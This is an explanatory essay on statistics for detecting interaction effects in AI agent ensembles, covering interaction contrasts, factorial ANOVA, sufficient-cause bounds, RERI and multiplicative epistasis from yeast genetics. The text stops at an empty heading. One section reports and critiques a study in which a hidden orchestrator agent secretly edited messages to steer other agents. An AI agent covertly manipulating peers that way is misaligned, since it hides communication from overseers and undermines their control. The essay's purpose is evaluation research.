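# Measuring non-additive failure in agent ensembles with interaction statistics

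## What it means for agents to fail more together than apart

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, running code, and sending messages. An agent ensemble is two or more agents whose outputs or actions jointly produce one outcome, whether or not they communicate. Evaluators often test agents one at a time, and companies then deploy them in groups. Interaction statistics are methods for judging whether a group fails more often than expected from what its parts do separately. Statisticians developed these methods for agricultural field trials, and geneticists developed them to study the combined effects of genes. Both had difficulty defining the expected result, because there are several ways to do so.

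Agents in a group can fail together for two main reasons. The first is that errors can spread from agent to agent, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. In their example, a system that reviews research literature, a lead agent splits the user's query among specialised subagents, so a mistake by one agent can carry over to another. The second reason is that agents that share a base model or a set of tools may fail on the same things, even when no error spreads between them. Bengio and colleagues say that empirical evidence on how often such failures happen in deployed systems is still limited, and that systematic evaluations of agent reliability are few and lack standardisation.

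*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) concludes that whoever deploys a multi-agent system should test for behaviours that emerge from the agents' interaction, even if each agent has already passed as safe. This seems right. But if a group of two agents fails in 24% of runs, the evaluator still has to calculate whether their individual failure rates account for that figure or whether combining them added failures.

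### Four cells and a subtraction

Suppose a coding agent writes a change to a program, and a reviewing agent reads the change and approves or rejects it. A run is one task from a fixed set, ending with the reviewer's decision. We count a run as a failure if the reviewer approves a faulty change. Rejected changes don't count as failures, though they may waste time. The failure rate is the share of runs, on a stated set of tasks, in which a stated failure occurs. The same agents would have a different rate on harder tasks or under a broader definition of failure.

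The evaluator can fill each role with a strong model or a weak one. Anything that the evaluator switches between levels in this way is a factor, so there are two factors here, the coder's model and the reviewer's model, with two levels each. One combination of levels is a cell, and every cell has its own failure rate. These four rates are invented, to keep the sums easy:

| | Strong reviewer | Weak reviewer |
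|---|---|---|
| Strong coder | 2% | 8% |
| Weak coder | 6% | 24% |

When both models are strong, the pair fails in 2% of runs. Weakening only the coder adds 4 percentage points, and weakening only the reviewer adds 6. If each change had the same effect regardless of the other, weakening both would add 10 points, giving a failure rate of 12%, called the additive expectation. The weak pair actually fails in 24% of runs.

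The interaction contrast measures the gap. It is the rate with both changes, minus the rate with each change alone, plus the rate with neither:

24 − 6 − 8 + 2 = 12 percentage points

(Why add the 2 back? Because the 6 and the 8 both already include it, so subtracting the two of them removes it once too often.)

The same number also measures how much the effect of one weak agent depends on the other agent. A weak coder lowers performance by 4 points when the reviewer is strong and by 16 when the reviewer is weak, a difference of 12. A weak reviewer lowers it by 6 points when the coder is strong and by 18 when the coder is weak, which is also a difference of 12. In statistics, an interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. An evaluator would have as much reason to attribute the 12 points to the coder as to the reviewer, so they can't be assigned to either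 agent alone.

Biologists use the same formula. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2015), in *The context-dependence of mutations*, write it for two mutations in a protein as (y₁₁ − y₁₀) − (y₀₁ − y₀₀), where y is the measured trait and each digit is 1 if that site carries the mutation and 0 if it doesn't. If the first digit stands for the coder, the second for the reviewer, and 1 means "weak", this is (24 − 6) − (8 − 2).

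The weak pair fails in 240 of 1,000 runs. The strong pair's failure rate accounts for 20 of these failures, the coder's weakness alone for 40 more, and the reviewer's weakness alone for another 60, which leaves 120. Those 120 are a difference between rates, not a special kind of failure, so nobody can tell from the logs whether a particular failure belongs to the 120 or the 40.

The contrast can also be negative. If the weak pair had failed in only 9% of runs, the contrast would have been 9 − 6 − 8 + 2 = −3 points, meaning that the two weaknesses together would have raised the failure rate by less than the sum of their separate increases.

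An evaluator who starts from the strong pair and swaps one model at a time measures failure rates of 2%, 6% and 8%, which all look tolerable, and never tests the pair with both models swapped, which fails 24% of the time. The first three rates are equally compatible with a rate of 9%, 12% or 24% for that pair.

### Three questions in one phrase

"Failing more together than apart" could mean that the members' failures coincide more often than they would by chance. It could also mean that the ensemble fails more than its members' solo results predict, or that the effect of changing one agent depends on another agent, which the interaction contrast measures. It isn't hard to build cases in which exactly one of these holds.

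Two agents translate the same 1,000 safety notices, one into French and one into German, without any contact. Each gets 100 wrong. If the failures were unrelated, the agents would have about 10 failures in common (10% of 10%). They have 50 in common, far more than chance would explain, perhaps because some of the originals are ambiguous. Suppose one bad translation is enough to spoil a notice. A rule like this, which determines the ensemble's result from its members' results, is called a composition rule. From the solo records, we would expect 100 + 100 − 50 = 150 spoiled notices, and the ensemble spoils 150. Suppose also that the share of spoiled notices falls from 15% to 12% when a stronger model replaces either translator, and to 9% when stronger models replace both. Each replacement then lowers the share by 3 points whatever the other translator is, so the interaction contrast is zero.

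(An evaluator who knew only the two failure rates, and assumed independence, would have predicted 190 spoiled notices. Under this composition rule, coinciding failures make the ensemble do *better* than that prediction.)

An ensemble can do worse than its solo results predict. Suppose the same two translators, working alone, each spoil 100 notices, with 10 spoiled by both, the overlap expected by chance. The solo records then predict 100 + 100 − 10 = 190 spoiled notices. When the translators work as a team, they exchange notes on terminology, some of which are wrong, and the team spoils 300 notices, 110 more than predicted. If one stronger model lowers the team's failure rate from 30% to 25%, and two lower it to 20%, the contrast is 30 − 25 − 25 + 20 = 0. In this case the damage comes from working together, but there is no interaction in the statistical sense.

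The coder and reviewer can supply the remaining case. Suppose the strong coder writes a faulty change in 10% of runs and the weak coder in 30%. Suppose the strong reviewer misses 20% of faulty changes and the weak reviewer 80%, regardless of who wrote them. The ensemble fails only when a fault occurs and the reviewer misses it, so the four predicted rates are:

- both strong: 10% × 20% = 2%
- only the coder weak: 30% × 20% = 6%
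- only the reviewer weak: 10% × 80% = 8%
- both weak: 30% × 80% = 24%

These are the four rates in the table. The faults and the misses coincide no more often than they would by chance, and testing each agent separately is enough to predict every cell exactly. The interaction contrast is still 12 points, because a weak reviewer lets more faults through when there are more to miss. Explaining it doesn't require the agents to interfere or collude with each other.

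I would not call the 12 points an illusion, though.

Someone deciding which of the two models to upgrade needs to know that a weak reviewer lowers performance by 6 points when paired with a strong coder and by 18 when paired with a weak one. But the interaction contrast can't answer questions about coincidence or solo prediction, if only because it uses different data. Measuring coincidence requires a task-by-task record for each agent, and solo prediction requires solo records, a composition rule and some joint runs. The interaction contrast requires joint runs in all four cells and no solo runs.

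### Where the statistics come from

Geneticists call interaction epistasis, a word that has had two meanings for about a century. *The Language of Gene Interaction* (Phillips, 1998) credits it to William Bateson, who seems to have used it first in 1908 and explained it most clearly in 1909. It translates as "standing upon", and Bateson meant that one gene masks another. *Epistasis* (Cordell, 2002) illustrates this with the hair colour of mice. Mice with any copy of a variant G are grey. Among mice without G, those with any copy of a variant B are black and the rest are white. G therefore masks B, which makes a visible difference only in mice without G.

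The statistician Ronald Fisher used a broader definition, which doesn't require one gene to hide another. In *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918), he tried to explain measured traits such as height by the joint action of many genes. The convenient assumption was that the genes' effects add up, and he used "epistacy" for any "deviation from the addition of superimposed effects". In his example, sex is treated as a genetic factor, and there is epistacy if other factors affect the two sexes to different extents. The 12 points in the coder-reviewer case are epistacy in this sense.

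According to Cordell, a reviewer of Fisher's paper immediately pointed out that the two definitions were not equivalent, but later geneticists used one word for both. Fisher's definition is much easier to apply to agents. Bateson's mice have a definite colour for each combination of genes, whereas a combination of models only makes failure more or less likely, and *Link Functions in Multi-Locus Genetic Models* describes how hard it is to define masking in such cases. Masking can be hard to interpret even when outcomes are certain. Cordell considers a disease that affects only people with a risk variant at both of two genes. Neither variant has a visible effect without the other, so each gene masks the other and neither can be singled out as the one doing the masking. The coder and reviewer are a similar case, since they fail only when the coder introduces a fault and the reviewer misses it.

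Fisher returned to interaction in work on potatoes at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Fisher and Mackenzie (1923), in *Studies in crop variation. II. The manurial response of different potato varieties*, examined the common assumption that varieties of a crop respond differently to different manures, which is a claim about interaction between variety and manure. They were suspicious of its popularity because experimenters tended to underestimate the error in field trials and, when two trials disagreed, could easily attribute what might have been noise to a difference between varieties. Anyone who computes a contrast from a few dozen runs per cell may likewise be tempted to explain noise as interaction.

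Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, made a first attempt at principles for designing trials that would be more precise and yield a valid estimate of their own error. This work led to the factorial experiment, which runs every combination of the factors' levels, and to analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the results among the factors and their interactions. Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, credits Fisher with developing the idea of interaction in this setting.

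Engineers were slow to start varying several factors in the same experiment, and the statistician George Box thought they had missed improvements as a result. In *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, he describes an experiment on ball bearings in which two factors, the shape of the outer ring and the heat treatment of the inner ring, increased a bearing's life fivefold when the engineers raised both together. Manufacturers had been making such bearings for decades without finding this, probably, Box thought, because most engineers changed one factor at a time. An evaluator who tests agents one at a time would likewise miss effects that appear only when agents are combined, including harmful ones.

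### Add, multiply or fit

This leaves open what the joint failure rate should be if the two changes do not interact. Poelwijk and colleagues insist on settling that before measuring anything, because epistasis is a departure from independence, and measuring it requires a definition of independence. Occasionally physics supplies the definition. When two proteins bind, for instance, independent mutations contribute energies that add. Most traits have no such law, so researchers have to justify the definition they choose. The same is surely true of AI agents' failure rates.

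One possible reason is how the parts are connected. *A mathematical framework for the quantitative analysis of genetic buffering* pairs addition with genes that act in parallel and multiplication with genes that act in series, and reserves "epistasis" for departures from whichever rule applies. A coder followed by a reviewer looks like a series, but less so if the reviewer sends work back with comments and the coder gradually learns what the reviewer accepts.

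There are three main views of what failure rate to expect when both agents are weak. On the additive view, each change should add a fixed number of percentage points, so the weak pair should fail in 12% of runs, and its actual rate of 24% is 12 points too high. On the multiplicative view, each change should multiply the failure rate by a fixed factor. A weak coder triples the rate and a weak reviewer quadruples it, so the expected rate is 2% × 3 × 4 = 24% and there is no excess. On the third view, the evaluator should use the data to estimate the scale on which the effects of the changes come closest to adding up, rather than choosing either rule in advance, and count as interaction only what remains on that scale.

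## Counting extra failures with factorial experiments and ANOVA

The best argument for the additive view is that if each failure costs about the same, the total cost depends only on how many there are. A company that runs a coder and a reviewer on 1,000 tasks a week has to pay to find and repair the damage from every faulty change that gets through. In the coder-reviewer example, the weak pair's 120 failures beyond the additive expectation each cost about as much as any other failure, even if a multiplication rule could have predicted them.

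Epidemiologists make the same argument about disease. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, imagine 100 doses of a drug and two groups of patients. The drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in the first group and from 4% to 10% in the second. Both rates rise by a factor of 2.5, so on a ratio scale it makes no difference who gets the doses. But 100 doses produce three extra cures in the first group and six in the second. If the second group's rate rose only to 9%, its ratio would be lower than the first group's, even though the drug would still produce more extra cures there.

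The same pattern appears in real data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. Asbestos multiplied the risk by 6.1 for non-smokers and by only 4.7 for smokers. But it added about 36 cases per 1,000 smokers, compared with about 6 per 1,000 non-smokers, so removing it from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

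The STROBE statement, a 2007 reporting guideline quoted in Thompson and Zhao's *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* (2020), describes a consensus that the additive scale is better suited to public health and clinical decisions. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) say that recent work also favours it. However, VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, of which 61% examined interaction and only one reported an additive measure, very likely because standard software prints a multiplicative one by default. They recommend reporting both measures.

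The argument requires countable failures that do roughly equal harm, and VanderWeele and Knol accept that it is much weaker when the outcome is a continuous score. It also concerns how much harm failures do, and gives no reason to think that two unrelated weaknesses would produce a failure rate of 12%.

### A two-by-two experiment, step by step

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 tasks and randomly assigns 250 to each of the four cells. Without random assignment, the weak pair might get the harder tasks, and the contrast would partly measure task difficulty.

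(Logs from a deployed system are weaker evidence. Suppose the company randomised the reviewer but let each department pick its own coder. The logs would still show where a strong reviewer helps most. They would not show what happens when a department switches coder, because the departments that picked the weak one may also have the messier code. VanderWeele and Knol make the same point about a housing programme for homeless people, in which researchers can randomise the housing but not whether someone has a job.)

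The evaluator counts the failures in each cell and averages the rates along the rows and columns:

| | Strong reviewer | Weak reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coder | 5 of 250 (2%) | 20 of 250 (8%) | 5% |
| Weak coder | 15 of 250 (6%) | 60 of 250 (24%) | 15% |
| Average | 4% | 16% | 10% |

A main effect is the difference between two of these averages. The coder's is 15 − 5 = 10 points and the reviewer's is 16 − 4 = 12. The coder's effect is 4 points with a strong reviewer and 16 with a weak one, so the main effect of 10 is halfway between them and matches neither. The reviewer's 12 doesn't match its effect with either coder.

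Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, splits up the variation in the results. Score each failed run 1 and every other run 0. The overall average is 0.10, and the squared distances of all 1,000 scores from it add up to 90. That total has four parts:

- Coder: each run sits in a row whose average is 5 points from the overall one, which gives 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5.
- Reviewer: the column averages are 6 points away, which gives 1,000 × 0.06² = 3.6.
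- Interaction: the row and column averages alone would put the weak pair at 10 + 5 + 6 = 21%. It is at 24%, and every other cell is also 3 points off, which gives 1,000 × 0.03² = 0.9.
- Variation among runs in the same cell: the remaining 83.0.

The 21% differs from the additive expectation of 12% because ANOVA fits the best additive pattern to all four cells at once, so the 12-point contrast appears as a 3-point misfit in each cell.

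The F test compares the interaction with the noise, which is the variation within cells. It divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons behind it, and takes the ratio. The interaction has 1 degree of freedom and the noise has 1,000 − 4 = 996, so F = 0.9 ÷ (83.0 ÷ 996) = 10.8. If there were no interaction, F would average about 1, and chance would produce a value this large about once in 1,000 experiments.

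Researchers often also report an effect size called partial eta squared, which here is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 83.0) = 0.011. This looks negligible, even though the interaction accounts for half of the weak pair's failures, because single yes-or-no results vary so much that almost any cause explains little of the variation.

At the other extreme, *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) reports a partial eta squared of 0.960 for the interaction between model family and output format, with routing accuracy as the outcome. Zhou and Chan tested routers, models that decide which part of a system should handle a request, in 48 configurations with 324 requests each. But they analysed one percentage per configuration rather than individual requests, and those percentages barely changed when the remaining settings did, so the error term was very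 small. For one outcome, F reached 174,172. The interaction is easier to judge in percentage points. Compared with one of the ordinary formats, a compressed format lowered accuracy by 23 points on Gemini and 60 on Llama, a difference of about 36 points between the two models.

### One data set, several "main effects"

Most software runs the analysis as a regression, and the analyst has to choose numbers to stand for "strong" and "weak". The choice changes the coefficients. All three rows below reproduce the same four failure rates exactly, in percentage points:

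| Strong, weak | Constant | Coder | Reviewer | Coder × reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| −1, +1 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| −½, +½ | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

With 0/1 coding, the coder's coefficient is the effect of a weak coder *when the reviewer is strong*. With −1/+1 coding, it is half the main effect, and the product term's coefficient is a quarter of the contrast. The reviewer's coefficient is 6 in both rows by coincidence. *Reconciling design-based and model-based causal inferences for split-plot experiments* (2021) recommends shifting 0 and 1 down by a half, as in the last row, to get the standard factorial effects directly from the regression.

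This causes confusion because software tends to label all of these "main effects". With 0 and 1 coding, the usual test of the coder's 4 points gives p = 0.12. With either of the other codings, the test of the coder gives F = 30. So two analysts could use the same 1,000 runs, and one could report that the coder's model made no significant difference while the other reported that it mattered a great deal. The interaction test gives the same result under all three codings.

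### When failures are rare

The F test assumes that runs are independent, that results vary equally in every cell, and that the averages are roughly normally distributed. Yes-or-no outcomes break the second assumption because their variance, p(1 − p), depends on the failure rate p. In the example, the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for the strong pair and 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824 for the weak pair, about nine times as much.

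Pooling the variance does little harm to the interaction test when every cell has the same number of runs, because the standard error of the contrast then depends on the average of the four variances. It can do more harm when the numbers differ. Suppose the evaluator gives the weak pair 100 runs and the other cells 300 each, and the rates stay the same. The standard formula then gives a standard error of 3.6 points for the contrast, when it should be 4.8, because the noisiest cell has the fewest runs and the formula assumes that all cells are equally noisy.

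A simple remedy is to keep the regression, called a linear probability model when the outcome is yes-or-no, and use robust standard errors, which let each cell have its own variance. With 250 runs per cell, the contrast is then 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 19. The p-value for the coder's 4 points falls from 0.12 to 0.02. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, show that random assignment is enough to justify these standard errors, so failures don't have to be normally distributed.

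Alternatively, the evaluator can bootstrap the interval. She draws 250 runs with replacement from each cell's results, computes the contrast, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these contrasts. If she ran any task more than once, whether in one cell or several, she should draw whole tasks instead of individual runs, because results on the same task tend to be similar.

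Neither method can compensate for a lack of observed failures. At a true failure rate of 2%, a cell of 40 runs has a 45% chance of containing no failures. Its estimated variance is then zero and every bootstrap draw from it also contains no failures, so both methods treat the cell's failure rate as if it were known exactly.

### Runs that need both weaknesses to fail

It would also be useful to know whether there are tasks on which the pair fails only because both models are weak.

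Epidemiologists approach this with Kenneth Rothman's model of "causal pies". Each pie is a set of conditions that together are enough to cause a disease, and two factors have a sufficient-cause interaction if they belong to the same pie. For a bad approval, one pie might be a weak coder plus an ambiguous request, and another might be a weak coder, a weak reviewer and a very long change. According to *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, two yes-or-no factors allow nine classes of pie, but an experiment gives only four rates to estimate them from, so it can't recover the whole mix. It can still give a minimum for how common pies that need both factors are.

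Imagine running 100 tasks in all four cells. The weak pair fails on 24 of them. A weak coder with a strong reviewer fails on 6, so at most 6 of the 24 would have failed through the coder's weakness alone. By the same reasoning, at most 8 would have failed through the reviewer's alone. Even if those two groups don't overlap, that leaves

24 − 6 − 8 = 10

tasks that fail when both models are weak and pass when only one is. Tyler VanderWeele and James Robins published this result in 2007 and 2008, and VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, extend it to any number of factors.

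Some of the 10 tasks might, oddly, also fail when both models are strong. Subtracting the 2 tasks that the strong pair fails leaves at least 8 that fail with two weak models and in no other cell. This is masking in Bateson's sense, since each weakness causes these failures only when the other is present. VanderWeele and Richardson note that some geneticists seemed to think no statistical test for masking existed.

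A less strict condition is enough if weakening a model never prevents a failure, an assumption called monotonicity. Any task that fails with two strong models then fails in all four cells, so the calculation subtracts it twice, once in the 6 and once in the 8. Adding those 2 tasks back gives the interaction contrast, 24 − 6 − 8 + 2 = 12. Under monotonicity, any positive contrast means that some tasks fail only when both models are weak.

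Monotonicity has to hold for every task, not just on average, and we can't confirm it from the data. VanderWeele and Knol find it plausible that smoking never protects anyone from lung cancer, but not that alcohol never protects anyone from a stroke. Monotonicity looks doubtful for coders, so 10 is the safer figure here. A weak model may make a crude mistake that any reviewer rejects, on a task where a strong model makes a subtle one that gets through.

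Even the 10% bound depends on assumptions. The evaluator must have assigned the runs at random, and one run must not affect another, as it could if agents kept a shared memory between tasks. The proof also assumes that each task has a fixed result in each cell, but language models usually pick their words partly at random and may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. For such agents, the bound applies to runs with their random draws held fixed. The 10% could then be a tenth of the tasks failing every time, or all of the tasks failing a tenth of the time. It is also an estimate, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 17% at 250 runs per cell.

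We can't tell from a negative result whether any notices needed both weaknesses to go wrong. For example, the translators who worked as a team failed 30% of the time with two weaker models and 25% with one, which gives 30 − 25 − 25 = −20.

The bound is useful for planning upgrades. If a run fails only when both models are weak, upgrading either one prevents the failure. At least 10 of the weak pair's 24 failures per 100 tasks would disappear whichever model the company replaced, so it can choose the cheaper upgrade. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* gives the corresponding test for runs that succeed only with both upgrades. In the example, the contrast is 98 − 94 − 92 + 76 = −12, which gives no evidence of such runs.

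As with the interaction contrast, a positive result doesn't mean the agents affect each other. VanderWeele and Knol describe a cancer that develops in two independent stages, each with a baseline probability of 1%. One exposure raises the probability of one stage to 2%, another raises that of the other stage to 5%, and neither affects the other's stage. The cancer risk is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second and 0.10% with both, which passes even the strictest of these tests. Similarly, suppose the weak coder makes every mistake the strong one makes and adds faults on 20% of tasks, while the weak reviewer misses everything the strong one misses and adds misses on 60%. Then 20% × 60% = 12% of tasks fail only when both agents are weak.

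### Relative excess risk

Sometimes an evaluator has only ratios, for instance because a developer has published "three times as many failures" and no rates. Rothman's relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI, recovers the direction of the additive interaction from them. It is the ratio for both changes, minus the ratio for each change alone, plus 1. Two weak models fail 12 times as often as two strong ones, a weak coder alone 3 times and a weak reviewer alone 4 times:

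RERI = 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6

The RERI is the 12-point contrast divided by the strong pair's 2%. An RERI above 0 means the contrast is positive. Above 1, some runs would fail with both weaknesses but not with just one, even without assuming monotonicity. Above 2, some of those runs would also succeed with neither weakness. In VanderWeele and Knol's example, diarrhoeal disease was 2.63 times as common with rotavirus alone as with neither infection, 1.13 times as common with the parasite *Giardia* alone, and 10.72 times as common with both, so the RERI is 7.96. Its 95% interval is 3.13 to 18.92, entirely above 2.

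The size of a RERI is a poor guide to harm because it depends on the baseline. An ensemble with failure rates of 2%, 3%, 3% and 6% and another with rates of 1%, 2%, 2% and 5% both have a contrast of 2 percentage points, but their RERIs are 1 and 2. Odds ratios can replace the risk ratios only if failures are rare in every cell, usually below 10%. In the coder-reviewer example, they would give about 9 instead of 6.

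### An experiment with invisible orchestrators

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) used a factorial design to study groups of five agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first factor was whether the group had a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator, or no hierarchy. The hidden orchestrator edited and redistributed messages at set points, and the other agents saw only a notice that team policy had changed. The second factor was whether every agent also received a long set of ethical instructions. The main analysis used 25 runs in each of the six resulting cells.

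In those runs the agents played people in a shared residence whose automated management made increasingly abusive demands, ending with an order to choose someone to send out into the freezing cold. Fukui scored the transcripts on four measures, largely by counting keywords. The Dissociation Index combines the share of an agent's actions that were private monologue with protective words, minus sexual words. The Collective Pathology Index also starts from private monologue, but adds sexual words and subtracts protective ones. The remaining two count signs of deliberation and references to other agents as individuals. These are the tests for interaction between organisation and instructions:

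| Measure | F | p | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissociation Index | 0.58 | 0.562 | 0.008 |
| Collective Pathology Index | 6.37 | 0.002 | 0.081 |
| Deliberation | 1.95 | 0.146 | 0.026 |
| Recognition of others | 0.89 | 0.413 | 0.012 |

One of the four tests is significant, and it would remain so after a Bonferroni correction for four tests (0.002 × 4 = 0.008). Fukui also lists a preregistered hypothesis about interaction on the Dissociation Index as supported, but the F of 13.98 given for it is for the main effect of organisation. The value for the interaction on that index is the 0.58 in the table.

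With a hidden orchestrator, the Collective Pathology Index averaged 1.94 without the ethical instructions and 1.08 with them. Across all three kinds of organisation, the instructions made almost no difference on average (F = 0.04), so the index must have been higher with the instructions in at least one of the other two. The effect of the instructions therefore seems to have changed direction, not just size, depending on how the group was organised.

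It is harder to say what changed, because the index adds up three counts and any of them could have produced the interaction. The instructions also explicitly forbid sexual content. Fukui considered whether that ban could explain the pattern, but the several checks reported test the effect of organisation, not the interaction. The index is also a standardised word count rather than a failure rate, so a difference of 0.86 doesn't translate into a number of failed runs, and the cost argument for the additive scale doesn't apply.

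The experiment did include a task where failure could be recognised. In another 125 runs, groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors, and every group found at least one, so no cell had any failures to analyse. Some cells had only 20 runs, and a cell with a true failure rate of 14% would still show no failures in 20 runs about 5% of the time. The keyword scoring was also generous, since it recorded at least one hit for all 60 groups that reviewed a specification *without* planted errors.

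The significant interaction doesn't show whether agents influenced each other. Both factors apply to the whole group, so either every agent got the ethical instructions or none did. The interaction means that the instructions had different effects in differently organised groups. This could happen because agents reacted to one another or because each reacted separately to its own prompt and messages. The experiment also had no condition in which agents worked alone.

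Another comparison in the study comes closer, between ordinary agents under a hidden orchestrator and agents in groups without a hierarchy. Both had the same role prompt, so any difference between them should come from the messages they received. With the ethical instructions in place, private monologue made up 11% of actions for agents under an orchestrator and 6% for agents without one. This suggests that the orchestrator's interventions changed how the other agents behaved, though Fukui did not preregister the comparison and calls it exploratory.

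## Comparing with independence, as genetics and reliability engineering do

Suppose the weak coder and the weak reviewer had failed together in 12% of runs, which would make the interaction contrast zero. The weak coder writes a faulty change in 30% of runs, so the weak reviewer would have missed 40% of those faults, compared with 80% of the strong coder's. This additive result would mean that the reviewer caught a much larger share of faults when paired with the weaker coder, which is odd to count as no interaction.

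The main argument for the multiplicative view is that if a run fails only when two things go wrong, and neither makes the other more or less likely, their probabilities multiply. This is how the 24% in the table arose. The additive expectation can still serve as a baseline for measuring losses from failures. But it is the wrong baseline for testing whether one agent changes how well another works, because it doesn't correctly predict what would happen without that effect.

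Adding the effects can also produce an impossible failure rate. If one change raises the failure rate from 10% to 60% and another raises it from 10% to 70%, the additive expectation for both together is 120%.

### How geneticists find epistasis in yeast

The largest body of experience with multiplicative expectations comes from baker's yeast. It has about 6,000 genes and can survive without most of them, so geneticists can delete genes singly and in pairs and see how fast each strain grows. A strain's fitness is usually its growth rate relative to unmutated yeast. If deleting one gene lowers fitness to 0.8 and deleting another lowers it to 0.7, the multiplicative expectation for the double mutant is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Epistasis, written ε, is the observed fitness minus the expected one:

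ε = W₁₂ − W₁ × W₂

A double mutant with a fitness of 0.40 is sicker than expected, so its ε is −0.16, a negative interaction. In the extreme case, called synthetic lethality, yeast survives either deletion but not both, often because each gene can compensate for the loss of the other. A double mutant with a fitness of 0.70 has an ε of +0.14, a positive interaction. This can happen when both genes serve the same pathway, since the second deletion does little harm to a pathway that the first has already broken.

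*The Genetic Landscape of a Cell* (Costanzo, Baryshnikova and colleagues, 2010) tested 5.4 million gene pairs this way, using robots to cross mutant strains. About 170,000 pairs, roughly 3%, interacted, with about twice as many negative interactions as positive. *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to about 23 million double mutants and found some 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, together about 4% of the double mutants.

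A test at the 5% level would flag more than a million of the 23 million pairs by chance alone, so the usual cut-off in both studies also requires ε to be above 0.08 or below −0.08. The robots measured colony size, which depends on more than fitness, so the supplement to the 2016 paper models size as the product of fitness, incubation time, systematic features of the experiment and random noise. Each double mutant usually had four colonies. The single mutants were measured far more often, with an average of 350 control screens for each strain in one of the two collections and 17 in the other. The geneticists also removed 319 strains whose results were too similar to those of other strains screened in the same batch.

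Agent evaluators could divide their effort the same way, running each agent alone more times than they run any single combination. An error in one agent's solo failure rate shifts the prediction for every ensemble that includes that agent.

*The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, 2025) compares the multiplicative rule with two others on data from this series of screens. Its premise is that most genes have specific jobs, so two genes picked at random should seldom interact, and a good rule should predict most pairs closely. Among pairs in which even the fitter single mutant had a fitness of only 72%, the median double mutant was 0.8% below the multiplicative prediction and 9.8% above the additive one. It was 16.8% below the prediction of the third rule, that a double mutant is exactly as fit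 as its less fit parent. Individual pairs varied a good deal, with the middle half covering a range 8% to 10% wide.

This is strong evidence about yeast, but a growth rate isn't a probability, so the argument about separate things going wrong doesn't explain it. Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues looked for an explanation in models of cell growth. In the simpler one, a cell divides a fixed amount of protein between metabolism, which makes building blocks, and translation, which assembles them, and it grows fastest when the two run at matching rates. If both start out equally efficient, halving the efficiency of either one lowers growth to 2/3 of normal, because the cell shifts protein towards the weakened process. Halving both lowers growth to 1/2. Multiplication predicts 4/9, addition 1/3 and the less-fit-parent rule 2/3, so multiplication is the closest but isn't exact. It comes close in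 this model because the two processes adjust to each other, not because they are independent. The yeast screens therefore show that a multiplicative expectation can be practical on a huge scale, but not that agents' failure rates should multiply.

### Four definitions of "no interaction"

Yeast geneticists did not always multiply growth rates. Mani, St.Onge and colleagues (2008), in *Defining genetic interaction*, compared four definitions then in use. Here they are for the single mutants with fitnesses of 0.8 and 0.7, supposing that the double mutant turns out to have a fitness of 0.60:

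| Definition | Expected fitness | Value | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the smaller of W₁ and W₂ | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Product | W₁ × W₂ | 0.56 | +0.04 |
| Log | log₂[(2^W₁ − 1)(2^W₂ − 1) + 1] | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Additive | W₁ + W₂ − 1 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

So the same strain is sicker than expected under Minimum and healthier than expected under the other three. Minimum is based on the idea of a bottleneck. If one mutation already limits growth severely, a milder problem elsewhere in the cell may make no further difference.

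The remaining definitions all use multiplication but apply it to different measures of fitness, so a geneticist has to choose a measure before multiplying. Product multiplies growth rates. Additive multiplies population sizes after the time that normal yeast takes to double, which means adding growth rates, because a growth rate is an exponent. Log multiplies the number of new cells per original cell in the same time.

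The choice between Minimum and Product made a large difference. Mani and colleagues reanalysed growth measurements of yeast lacking pairs of genes involved in DNA repair. Of 280 pairs that another laboratory had also tested, 107 had a negative interaction under Minimum, but only 37 did under Product. The other laboratory, using Minimum, had reported 63 weak negative interactions among these pairs, and Mani and colleagues confirmed 21 of them using Product. This was a problem for the field because studies that used Minimum were the only support for 52% of the 13,901 negative interactions then on record in yeast.

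To decide which definition was most useful, Mani and colleagues checked whether interacting genes were known to share a specific function. Among pairs with a positive interaction, 11 of 18 shared one under Product and 16 of 26 under Additive, but only 1 of 6 under Minimum. When mutations are severe, Additive can predict a negative growth rate. It did so for 35 pairs in yeast exposed to a DNA-damaging chemical, because their single-mutant fitnesses summed to less than 1. All 35 double mutants grew, so Additive classified every one as a positive interaction, compared with 8 under Product. Mani and colleagues preferred Product or Log for finding functionally related genes, though they did not rule out Minimum in some circumstances.

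When both single mutants had a fitness above 90%, the four definitions gave statistically indistinguishable results.

### Any failure or all failures

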